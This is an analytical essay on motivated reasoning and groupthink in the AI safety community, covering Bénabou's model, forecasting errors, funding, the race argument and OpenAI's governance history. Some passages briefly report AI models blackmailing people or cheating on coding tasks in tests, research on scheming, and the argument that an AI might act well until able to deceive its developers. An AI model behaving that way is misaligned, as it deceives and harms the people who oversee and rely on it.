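More recently, Amanda Rotella and colleagues found in a meta-analysis that moral licensing was considerably stronger when someone was explicitly watching the participants. If that is right, licensing depends more on reputation than on a private sense of having earned a lapse. People who have just been seen behaving well can do something doubtful and expect observers to interpret it kindly. Members of a small community often know who has donated a kidney or half their salary, so this kind of licensing could occur there. But nobody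 has shown that it leads them to deceive donors or officials, and the evidence for wilful ignorance is much stronger.

### A researcher asked to raise money

Suppose a researcher works for a group that runs a summer programme to bring mathematicians into AI safety. Her director asks her to raise $500,000 for another year. She doubts that the programme is worth the money, and if asked, she would put the chance that it is at about 20 per cent. Nobody asks, and she doesn't write her estimate down, so she avoids finding out how strongly she disagrees with what she is about to say. A dated note of her estimate, written before she accepted the task, would have recorded that disagreement.

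She then looks for evidence by calling three of the forty people who have completed the programme, all suggested by the director. All three now work on AI safety and speak warmly about their summer, so she stops there. Contacting the other 37 would take two days. The calls tell her almost nothing about how many of the forty stayed in the field, because the director could have named three successes whether there were six or thirty. The same result from three people picked at random would be strong evidence, since if only six had stayed, it would happen only about once in 500 tries. She could test her own motives by asking whether she would have stopped after three calls if all three had left the field.

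She finds an old survey in which most respondents said the programme had changed how they thought about their careers, and she counts this as a success. When she hears that someone went into banking, she tells herself they will spread the ideas there. No outcome could be a failure by this standard, which lets her avoid learning whether the programme made any difference. She could find out by deciding in advance how many participants would have to stay in the field for it to count as a success, and by comparing participants with applicants who were narrowly rejected.

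Next she writes the proposal and presents it to six donors. She gets better at answering objections and spends hours thinking of reasons in favour. By the last meeting she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the programme is worth the money. Some of that change could be reasonable, because the work has taught her more about the programme. To separate learning from self-persuasion, the group could give the same file to a colleague who will not be raising money. If the colleague's estimate is 25 per cent, the information in the file probably doesn't explain most of her new confidence. The lawsuit experiment suggests an easier precaution, which is to have her read the file and record an estimate before she knows that she will be asking for money.

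Suppose a donor asks a fundraiser whether most former participants are still in the field. She can truthfully answer that everyone she spoke to is. If she notices that this is misleading and says it anyway, she is deceiving the donor. If she doesn't notice, her answer still misleads the donor, because she had earlier decided to stop calling people. In either case, the donor can check the answer by asking how many people she contacted and who chose them.

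The money arrives, and colleagues congratulate her at a conference before the new programme has begun. Following up the forty would now be embarrassing as well as tedious. A year later she remembers having always believed in the programme, apart from some worries about the budget. Without the note from the beginning, neither she nor anyone else can easily show that her memory is false.

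## How a group comes to share a convenient belief

The fundraiser's director, colleagues and donors also judge her programme and could correct her, but several of them have as much to lose from bad news as she does. If they avoid it too, she may find the truth even harder to accept.

In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis used the word "groupthink" to describe how policymakers had reached disastrous decisions such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He listed symptoms they had shown, such as feeling invulnerable, explaining away warnings together and putting pressure on anyone who disagreed. In his paper *Groupthink*, the economist Roland Bénabou worked out mathematically when one person's refusal to face bad news makes other people refuse too.

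### Bénabou's model

A group works on a joint project of uncertain value, θ. Everyone gets the same news about it. With probability *q* the news is good and θ equals *H*. Otherwise the news is bad and θ equals *L*, which is lower. Each person then decides whether to work on the project, at a cost *c*. A person's payoff when the project ends is

*U* = θ[α*e* + (1 − α)*ē*]

Here *e* is 1 if the person worked and 0 if not, and *ē* is the average of *e* for everyone else. The share of the payoff that depends on the person's own effort is α, so a low α means that each person's payoff depends mostly on what the others do. Bénabou measures θ against what the group could otherwise have done, so *L* is negative if the group would do better to stop.

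While the project runs, people in the model also enjoy or dread the payoff they expect, and *s* measures how much this feeling matters to them. After bad news, a person can accept it and stop working, or deny it by coming to believe that the news was good, and carry on. Denial may take mental effort, *m*, and a discount factor, δ, reduces the weight of later outcomes.

A person in denial is more hopeful while waiting but wastes effort on a bad project. The hope is limited because people know their own habits. Someone who always denies bad news can't trust a memory of good news, and can believe only that the project had a chance *q* of being good to begin with.

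Whether denial spreads depends on *L*. If *L* is negative, people who carry on after bad news harm their colleagues. Anyone who faces the news must then admit both that the project is bad and that their colleagues are making things worse, which makes the truth more painful and denial more tempting. If *L* is positive, colleagues who carry on still do some good. That makes the news easier to bear, so one person's denial reduces other people's need for it. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

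### A project with two people

Suppose Ana and Ben run a small organisation together and have just received bad news. Each person's payoff depends equally on both of them (α = ½). The chance of good news was 0.9, *H* is 2, *L* is −2, working lowers a person's payoff by 0.5, and *s* is 0.65. To keep the sums short, suppose also that denial takes no mental effort and nobody discounts the future. All these numbers are invented.

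If Ben faces the bad news and stops working, Ana can do the same and end up with 0. If she denies the news instead, she loses 0.5 to the effort of working and another 1 when the project fails, but looking forward to a payoff of 2 in the meantime is worth 0.65 × 2 = 1.3 to her. Her total is −0.2, so she does better to face the news.

If Ben denies the news and carries on, his work will lower Ana's payoff by 1 whatever she does. If she faces the news, she dreads that loss as well as suffering it, for a total of −1.65. If she joins him in denial, she spends 0.5 and loses 2, but she expects a payoff of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6, and hoping for it is worth 1.04. Her total is then −1.46, which is better than −1.65.

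| Ana's total | Ben faces the news | Ben denies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana faces the news | 0 | −1.65 |
| Ana denies it | −0.2 | −1.46 |

Ben's position is the same, so the pair can settle into facing the news together or denying it together. Both would be much better off facing it, but once they are in denial, neither gains by being the only one to stop. With these numbers, both outcomes are stable when *s* is between about 0.58 and 0.75. Below that range they always face bad news, and above it they always deny it. If Ana ran the same project alone, she would face bad news for any *s* up to 1.25, because she would bear the whole loss from her mistake.

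If the project is still worth a little after bad news, with *L* at 0.4, Ana gains 0.88 from habitual denial when Ben faces the news, but only 0.77 when he denies it. She prefers denial either way, but Ben's denial weakens her reason for it.

### What the model can explain

In a hierarchy, subordinates tend to copy their leader's attitude to bad news when her mistakes can ruin them but theirs can't do her much harm. Bénabou also finds that denial is more likely when people have few ways to leave. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, employees held on average 58 per cent of their pension portfolios in company shares. They could have sold at nearly any point, but most never did.

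The basic version of the model leaves out much of ordinary group life, since nobody in it argues, gains status or punishes a dissenter, and everyone sees the same evidence. Some experimental evidence supports its account of individuals. People who learn how they rank on an intelligence test respond less to bad news than they should, and some will pay not to learn their exact score. The evidence about groups was much thinner when Bénabou wrote. He knew of no formal study of a whole firm or market and relied mainly on case studies. One finding suggests that managers who packaged mortgages for investors believed in what they were selling. They were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries.

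Bénabou's mechanism is better suited to hopeful beliefs about existential risk, such as that the group's own research is reducing the danger or that a company's safety plan will work. It doesn't explain why a group would come to believe that AI may kill everyone, because that belief isn't comforting. *L* is negative for the research or the safety plan if it speeds up dangerous AI, or if it uses up people and money that would have done more good elsewhere.

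### Deference and double counting

A group can also share a false belief that nobody wanted to be true. Such a belief can spread through deference in a new field, where most people lack the time or skill to check it. Economists call one version of this herding. Bénabou distinguishes it from groupthink because people in a herd want accurate beliefs and would use better evidence if they had it, whereas people in groupthink already have the evidence and are in denial about it.

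Deference becomes more dangerous when people count the same opinion several times. Suppose a newcomer gives a claim a 20 per cent chance of being true, then meets five researchers who believe it. If each researcher reached that view independently, and each opinion doubles the odds, the newcomer should now be 89 per cent confident. But if all five got it from the same report, their opinions together justify only one doubling, which gives 33 per cent. The researchers may not remember where they got the idea, so asking them how confident they are won't reveal the problem.

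In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote a report of this kind, estimating when AI might transform the world, and it was very influential in the AI safety community. She estimated how much computing power such an AI might need, based partly on the human brain, and compared this with how fast computing power was growing. Her estimate centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, praises most of her reasoning but judges the date about twenty years too late.

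Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the later figure was about 200 per cent. Because of this and smaller errors, she had the effective computing power behind AI growing 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold. She had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and she relied largely on a single paper about image recognition.

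In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated version of the model, which moved the date to 2043 but still greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. Anyone who treated the two forecasts as independent was partly counting the same mistake twice. When John Crox later put newer figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030. A blogger called Nostalgebraist had already pointed out publicly how little research lay behind Cotra's number, so people who deferred to her overall forecast could have found its weak point.

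### Dependence on a few funders

Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI". Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Without the total from all funders, the figure doesn't show how concentrated the funding is. But Transformer also reports that government agencies have little interest in this research, and that a small circle of donors linked to effective altruism pays for many of the programmes that train new researchers.

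As described earlier, Habryka claims that applicants shaped their projects to please FTX and still do so around Open Philanthropy. He says that people also enforce norms that make little sense because they expect this to help them get money, and that it does help. He didn't name any of the research he considers bad, which makes the claim hard to assess.

A funder can also produce agreement without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 researchers apply for grants, and half think studying the internal workings of AI models is the best way to make AI safe. A funder who agrees with them gives grants to 30 from that half and 5 from the other. Now 86 per cent of the grant holders share the funder's opinion, and a newcomer who meets them at a conference could easily mistake this for the result of open debate.

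Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks something like this happened with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal parts. He called the surge of interest misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Saphra, the Harvard researcher, and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe joked that students need advisers, funders need people to fund and "There is free pizza." The field may also have grown because good researchers found it promising. Google DeepMind has since cut back some of its interpretability work, so fashion and funding have not kept everyone committed.

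Money could push beliefs about AI in either direction. In 2025 Yudkowsky complained that before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy had promoted the view that powerful AI was decades away and unlikely to kill everyone. He said that when it held a contest for essays that might change its mind, all the prizes went to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk. He thought grantees told the funder what it wanted to hear.

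People who knew the organisation's work disagreed. One said that many of its staff had expected transformative AI within 30 years and put the risk of ruin above 10 per cent, and that most of its AI safety money seemed to go towards preparing for such cases. Another pointed out that outsiders had been much further off. In 2020, Cotra predicted that training a model would cost $1 billion by 2025. In 2022, a panel of superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million.

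### Friends who are also colleagues

A researcher who doubts a funder's favourite idea may risk personal relationships as well as a grant. According to Transformer, it is hard to imagine an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a frontier AI company. Some people live, date and socialise entirely within the effective altruist and rationalist communities. For them, a public disagreement at work can spoil a friendship or make life at home awkward. In Bénabou's terms, they have few exits, although he had jobs and pensions in mind.

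Insiders also have practical reasons to stick together. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues. One common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

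In 2025 a group of researchers warned that close ties among researchers might bias studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. Most of the papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. The critics compared the field with research on ape language fifty years earlier, when people who badly wanted to find language in apes read too much into what the animals did. They wanted stricter experiments because they took the danger of scheming seriously.

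Close ties also have advantages. Friends can criticise a draft the same afternoon, while feedback from an academic conference takes at least three months. Such ties are also found in universities, where researchers marry each other and review each other's work. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled their conflicts of interest in good faith, but people acting in good faith can still overlook questions that their friends never ask.

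### The dispute over timelines

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky founded, argued that incentives were making people expect AGI too soon. Her first example was an unnamed organisation that expected AGI within about twenty years but kept many of its reasons secret, because publishing them might help someone build AGI sooner. A colleague remarked to her that this would make a very good lie, since nobody could disprove it.

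Taylor's main argument was that predicting near dates attracts money. The founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The project received €1.3 billion from the European Union but never produced the simulation. Fear of a rival also attracts money. In the 1980s a Japanese plan to build intelligent computers alarmed the United States, and some American scientists later said privately that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to get government support.

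She also thought people in the field punished doubters. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus recalled that after he attacked AI research in 1965, colleagues working on AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". More recently, researchers had told the critic Gary Marcus to offer his own solution if he disliked theirs. Taylor pointed out that this rule stops anyone from arguing that nobody has a solution yet. She called the result a scam, though she did not think most people were consciously lying.

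Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with rationalists, objected to using that word for honest reports of biased reasoning. He also thought someone could write an equally convincing essay about incentives to expect AGI to arrive late. Others described such incentives. Many AI researchers remembered earlier booms that had ended in ridicule and lost funding, so a cautious forecast looked more respectable. One person later recalled a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted that nobody repeat this outside, because they feared it would draw more people into building AI. Zachary Lipton, one of the professors Taylor had quoted against Marcus, agreed with much of her essay but said she had left out some context, and Taylor then added a note.

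Since then AI has advanced much faster than most people expected in 2019. METR estimates the length of task that AI models can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 it said its tests could no longer give reliable results for tasks longer than 16 hours. The dates in the forecasts Taylor attacked have not yet arrived, and people still disagree about what would count as AGI. But *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says serious estimates now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, which is close to what the secretive organisation had claimed. A participant in the original discussion wrote six years later that AI's promoters had been right in 2019 to call it underrated, whatever their motives.

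Taylor could still be right that some people believed in short timelines for bad reasons and got lucky. She had said she wasn't certain that AGI was more than twenty years away. But she admitted that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for short timelines were any good. Her account of the incentives therefore depended on a technical judgement that now looks wrong, and Cotra, a prominent insider, made a forecast that erred in the opposite direction from the bias Taylor described.

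### Salamon's account of what AI risk does to people

Anna Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking and hoped that some participants would go on to work on AI safety. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), she described her conversations with a few hundred people who were starting to take the dangers of AI seriously, a change she thought was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. People wondered whether they could ever justify buying a hot chocolate again, lost interest in hobbies, or could no longer relax with friends at the beach.

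Some people began to doubt that honesty mattered when the stakes were so high. Others stopped trusting themselves and decided that "some random person at MIRI or CEA" (CEA is the Centre for Effective Altruism) must know better than they did what to do with their lives. Salamon argued that honesty matters even more when the stakes are high, but that people who had never needed to work out why it matters could lose their commitment to it.

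Salamon also blamed the way CFAR helped people think about AI. Most people have habits that protect them from strange ideas, such as distrusting a group that feels wrong or refusing to give up everything for one goal. These habits can stop someone from considering AI risk at all, so a teacher who wants to help will be tempted to weaken them. CFAR taught participants to question their distaste and to make their goals more consistent. Some people became better at considering unusual ideas but worse at rejecting false ones. She called this disabling parts of the "epistemic immune system", and guessed that the damage was "strategically significant" but not overwhelming.

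Her explanation for why teachers miss the damage came from her time as a maths tutor. After some months, she realised that she had been unconsciously training her students to act as though they understood her, because their nods felt like success. A workshop leader who feels successful whenever a participant starts worrying about AI could make the same mistake. Participants may contribute by learning which reactions please the leader, and all of this can happen without anyone intending it.

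One reader couldn't see which of CFAR's lessons were supposed to be harmful, since learning not to dismiss an idea just because it sounds absurd seemed entirely good. Salamon replied that the difference is between learning about the world and learning to hide part of it from oneself or others, though she admitted that she wasn't fully satisfied with this distinction. The timelines dispute illustrates the reader's point, because someone who habitually dismissed strange claims about AI in 2019 would have rejected some nonsense but also a fairly accurate forecast.

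Her account is based on her own conversations, mostly with people who had sought out CFAR or were already worried about AI. Some may have been anxious or deferential beforehand, and she had no comparison group. Her testimony is still valuable because she was criticising her own organisation and had good reason to think well of its work.

### The charge that doom is unfalsifiable

Critics outside the community make a harsher complaint. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that no test could disprove the community's best-known argument that AI would cause human extinction. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and begin by saying that their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. The book they criticise is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that training produces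 AI systems with strange goals, and that such systems would kill everyone once they became powerful enough.

The three founders ask for a prediction about today's systems that could turn out wrong. They don't insist on seeing a murderous superintelligence before believing in one. Yudkowsky and Soares cite AI models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks or praised Hitler. The founders reply that humans do all these things, so these examples are poor evidence of alien goals. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that an AI system's friendly behaviour is weak evidence of its real goals, because companies trained it to act that way. The founders answer that, by the same reasoning, a colleague who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone. They expect developers to make AI safer by finding and fixing problems along the way, as engineers did with cars and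 aeroplanes.

If the critics are right that no observation could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, the community has a serious problem, because nothing could show its members that their central belief is wrong. But the critics also argue that chatbots' ordinary good behaviour is evidence against the theory, and if so, the theory does make predictions. Their better complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret the theory after each surprise. Readers could check this by comparing what the two men wrote before modern chatbots existed with what they say now.

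People who replied to the essay defended arguments that don't rest on experiments. They argued that an AI system might behave well until it was able to deceive its developers, so its earlier good behaviour would be weak evidence of safety. One person complained that when researchers produce deceptive behaviour in a test, sceptics dismiss the test as artificial. Evidence might be hard to get for these reasons, but the replies contain none, and they can't justify near-certainty that everyone will die.

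### What an incentive does and does not show

Barnett and colleagues would lose business if governments decided that automating work was too dangerous. That incentive affects how much their opinion is worth as evidence, but it doesn't make their argument wrong. The same is true of a charity that warns about AI and depends on donations.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AGI will arrive within ten years, and then hears an expert say that it will. (These numbers are invented too.) An expert with nothing to gain might say so 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false, so the listener's estimate should rise to 63 per cent. An expert whose company is raising money might say so 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 80 per cent of the time if it were false, so the estimate should rise only to 34 per cent. A listener who later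 discovers such a motive should therefore go back almost to 30 per cent, but not below it. The estimate should fall below 30 per cent only if the expert doesn't say that AGI is near, and silence from the expert who is raising money should lower it to about 10 per cent.

The views of people who dismiss the risk deserve less weight for the same reason. Investors in AI, engineers who enjoy building it, and people who would prefer not to worry all have a reason to find the danger implausible. Bénabou's model may fit them better than it fits the people who are afraid, because they are refusing bad news. He lists global warming among the problems prone to shared denial, since nobody can escape the consequences or do much about them alone.

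Listeners often give extra weight to people who speak against their own interests, but with AI it is hard to tell who is doing so. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for publishing claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its drawbacks. That suggests a warning from inside the company goes against the speaker's interests and is therefore credible. Yet Transformer also argues that company leaders turn warnings to their own advantage by saying that the technology could be catastrophic, then reassuring the public that they are building a safe version and must finish it before someone worse builds a dangerous one. Whether an executive's warning goes against the company's interests depends partly on the audience. A warning repeated to regulators who could restrict the product is more convincing than one made only to investors.

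## The belief that the right people must build AI first

Some of the people who warn that AI could destroy humanity also run companies that build it. Sam Altman gave a reason for building it in an email to Elon Musk in May 2015, seven months before OpenAI's launch. He thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn startup-like pay if it worked. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this message and many others between the founders.

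### The argument for racing responsibly

The full argument adds a few steps to Altman's email. It holds that powerful AI is coming whatever any one group does. Whoever builds it first will have a lot of influence over how safe it is and who benefits, so it should be someone careful. Careful people can lead only if they have the best researchers and huge amounts of computing power. Both cost money, and investors want results. A careful group that is worried about AI therefore has a duty to raise money and move fast, because holding back would let somebody worse build it first.

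Self-interest can influence every step of this argument. Someone who would enjoy building AI has a reason to think it inevitable, because then they are not to blame for hastening it. Musk said in June 2025 that he had held back for years before realising that it was happening whether he took part or not, and that "I'd rather be a participant." Founders also judge their own carefulness, and several rival companies cannot all be the most careful. Raising the necessary money also brings salaries, shares and fame. The duty to race has no obvious stopping point, since every company has either a lead to protect or a rival to catch.

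The claim that AI is coming anyway is also partly self-fulfilling, because each new AI company gives the others another competitor to outpace. OpenAI began as a counterweight to Google, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Musk started xAI after leaving OpenAI.

Still, the argument can be sound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careless company builds powerful AI first and 10 per cent if a careful one does. If a careful company joins the race with a 30 per cent chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20 per cent to 17. But one more competitor makes everybody hurry. Joining still helps if the hurry adds two percentage points to the risk, but makes things worse if it adds four. In general, let *p* be the careful company's chance of winning, *d* the difference in risk between a careless winner and a careful one, and *s* the risk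 added by the hurry. Joining is worthwhile only if *pd* > *s*.

A founder with a flattering view of their own company will overestimate *d*. If the company would really face a 16 per cent risk rather than 10, joining saves only 1.2 points and adds two. *d* also shrinks as the race tightens, because companies have less time for precautions. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race mathematically in 2013 and found that extra teams, and more hostility between them, can make a disaster more likely. So the argument works best for a company that gets far enough ahead to slow down before the dangerous part, and then does slow down.

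A company at the frontier can do good even if it doesn't build AI first. It can test safety methods on the most capable models, and rivals and governments may listen to its leaders when they would ignore an outside critic.

In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that greed is the main reason people join the race. They think AI leaders have got used to enormous risks, are too hopeful about some favourite idea for making AI safe, and say, without really picturing it, that everyone might die. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers usually aim to give a bridge less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. Amodei could answer that nobody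 has to build a particular bridge, whereas others will build AI without him, so he should compare the risk with Anthropic to the risk without it. That answer works only if others would build AI anyway, as Altman assumed in 2015.

Altman's comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests another difficulty, which is that people who join a project for one reason may stay for others, even good ones, after the first no longer applies. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would get an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany was nowhere near one. Joseph Rotblat left for that reason, but almost all his colleagues stayed. In a 1985 essay he recalled that the reason they gave most often was scientific curiosity, while others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan.

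### Ngo's charge of power-seeking

The belief that the right people need more power is not limited to companies. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024), published in July 2024, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the whole AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking". He meant that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, and favours job and grant applicants who worry about AI. He thought it did this more than most advocacy groups because its members judge actions by their consequences, feel unusual urgency and responsibility, and focus on elites.

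Ngo next claimed that the world defends itself against people who gather power, even when they have good arguments. He thought this was sensible, because people often invent such arguments afterwards. He counted hostility to billionaire philanthropy and the open-source AI movement among these defences. He also expected strategies that depend on power to become riskier, because people who are extremely good at power struggles will join in once they see how valuable AI is. He recommended informing the public, supporting competent officials whether or not they already worry about AI, and giving up the idea that it is one's job to "ensure" a good outcome, since that idea leads people to control others.

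Commenters quickly objected that Ngo had not mentioned his employer. He added a note that he worked at OpenAI and that nobody there had reviewed the post. In the post he wrote that AGI companies are strongly power-seeking but that everyone already knows this, and he did not discuss OpenAI's own pursuit of power. One critic replied that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was people trying to stop him and his colleagues from acquiring more power than any company ever had. Another believed he was sincere, but suspected that he still worked at OpenAI partly because he was the sort of person who sincerely believes things that suit the company.

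Others disputed the comparison. Someone asked whether Ngo was sure that the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society sought less power. Ngo, who had no measurements, answered that he had only said "most" groups. Habryka objected to treating the community as a single bloc. He said he had tried to build institutions that help other people decide well rather than ones that make his friends powerful, and that Open Philanthropy was barred from funding his organisation, Lightcone. Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian insisting he has nothing to do with the Baptists, though he agreed that Lightcone sought less power than almost any other group in the movement. Habryka granted that people would be tempted to define themselves out of an unflattering category.

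Ngo's most important disagreement was with a commenter who thought the danger from AI made some power-seeking necessary, provided there were limits on how the power was used. Ngo replied that this was how it felt from the inside, but from the outside he saw people whose biases about doom had led them to overrate power, a mistake he thought human minds make especially easily. Both descriptions could fit the same person. Ngo's list of activities is accurate, but it can't show whether the people doing them have judged the danger correctly.

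A later reviewer gave the post a score of zero for a different reason. The reviewer thought American politics would polarise any prominent issue, so AI safety would face a backlash however modestly its advocates behaved.

### OpenAI's founding emails

OpenAI's founders left an unusually full record of how they reasoned about power. The record is selective because OpenAI published some of their emails to defend itself and others came out through Musk's lawsuit.

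When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it promised that its research would be free from any obligation to make money and that AI would not be concentrated in a few hands. Three weeks later, someone warned Musk that publishing everything might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, so "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the meantime, and Musk answered "Yup" to his message.

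OpenAI did not plan to hide that it might become less open, though critics often treat this exchange as proof that its openness was a pretence. In March 2016, when a fact-checker from Wired magazine asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, its co-founder Greg Brockman drafted a fairly candid answer. He wrote that giving research away seemed best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He did not mention recruitment, though an idealistic researcher deciding whether to join would have liked to know how OpenAI's leaders saw the benefits of openness.

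According to OpenAI (2024), the founders then realised, in early 2017, that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and this changed their plans. By 13 July, Brockman reported that he, Musk and Sutskever all thought a non-profit might no longer be the right structure. Eight days later Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI and wrote that this was "Maybe another reason to change course." Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI researchers now cite competition with China to justify their work, but did not do so when OpenAI began. The emails partly support this. In 2015 the founders feared Google as a rival, and in 2017 Musk raised China as a further reason for a change they were already considering.

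The founders then disagreed about who should be in charge. OpenAI says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and to be chief executive. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that in September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told him the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had said he did not want such control, but that the negotiation had shown it mattered a great deal to him. They also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

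OpenAI rejected Musk's terms, and he left the board in February 2018. In 2019 OpenAI created a company, controlled by the non-profit, whose investors could earn limited profits. All four men had agreed that careful people should build AGI first, but within two years two of them were unsure whether either of the others was careful enough.

### The board crisis of 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. The directors gave no examples. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he was back with a mostly new board.

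The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the report. According to the summary, trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and the board's decision to remove him did not come from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The lawyers found that the board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. This leaves open whether he misled the directors, because he could have done so without the lawyers concluding that he had to be removed.

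Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, gave examples in a podcast that May. She said that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chair, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues and cited the review.

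Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman and then publicly regretted it. Testifying under oath in Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, he confirmed writing a long memo for the directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He said that much of his material came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of it with the people it concerned. His testimony shows that a senior colleague seriously believed the accusation, but it is weaker evidence about the individual incidents.

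After the review, Altman said he should have handled a dispute with one director with more grace and care. In January 2025 he called the whole affair a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, including himself.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the non-profit he had helped to fund. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that a jury must decide whether Altman had promised him that OpenAI would not become a for-profit company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). But Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving two of his original 26 claims (Fortune, 2026).

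On 18 May, after less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Under the verdict form, the jurors had to stop there, so they never decided who had told the truth. The judge accepted their finding. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", as quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". The verdict does not clear OpenAI of breaking its founding promise. However, Musk accepted a for-profit structure in 2017 and now owns a rival.

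The case is not over. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a law firm's Chinese-language account based on the court record, reports that Musk asked for a separate final judgment so he could appeal at once. When the account appeared, the judge had not granted one and Musk had not appealed. In his remaining claims, Musk accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition, for instance by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing rivals. The judge has expressed doubts about these claims because competition in AI is fierce. Musk is also contesting a countersuit from OpenAI, and since July a mediator has been trying to settle the whole dispute.

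In 2025, after months of negotiation with California's attorney general, OpenAI changed its structure again and became a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that the non-profit kept control and received a stake then worth $130 billion.

### Anthropic and the frontier

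Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic has defended racing responsibly more openly than any other company. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), it argued that safety researchers need access to the most capable models. It also said that it did not want to speed up AI progress, and that it had kept the first version of its chatbot Claude for research in 2022, releasing Claude only after its gap with the best public models had narrowed.

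Some people in the AI safety community believed that Anthropic had promised more than this. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 and presented the model's test scores as better than those of OpenAI's GPT-4. People on LessWrong said that Anthropic's leaders had privately given the impression that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Others doubted that Anthropic had ever made such a commitment, and no written promise has become public. The listeners may have mistaken a description of current practice for a promise, or the leaders may have let them believe something convenient.

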